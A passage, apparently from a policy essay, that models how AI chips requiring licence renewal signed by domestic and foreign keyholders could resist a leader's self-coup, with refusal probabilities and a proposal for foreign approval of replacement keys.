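| Four must refuse, or two if a domestic keyholder also refuses | 79% | 0.05% |

The advantage depends on the domestic keyholders. If each of them also wrongly refused 10% of the time, the chips would wrongly stop at 2.2% of renewals, more often than under the foreign quorum. If the leader had captured all three before the self-coup, the chance of stopping the chips would fall to 34%.

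Governments in Hungary, Turkey and other countries have gradually filled courts and public offices with their supporters, so capture is a serious risk. The foreign keyholders could make capture harder by controlling the replacement of domestic keys. If a new domestic key needed four foreign signatures, a leader who dismissed the chief justice could appoint a successor immediately, but the chips would not accept the successor's signature until four foreign keyholders had approved the new key. Until then, the leader would have to force the old chief justice to sign, or find four foreign keyholders willing to renew the licence without that signature.
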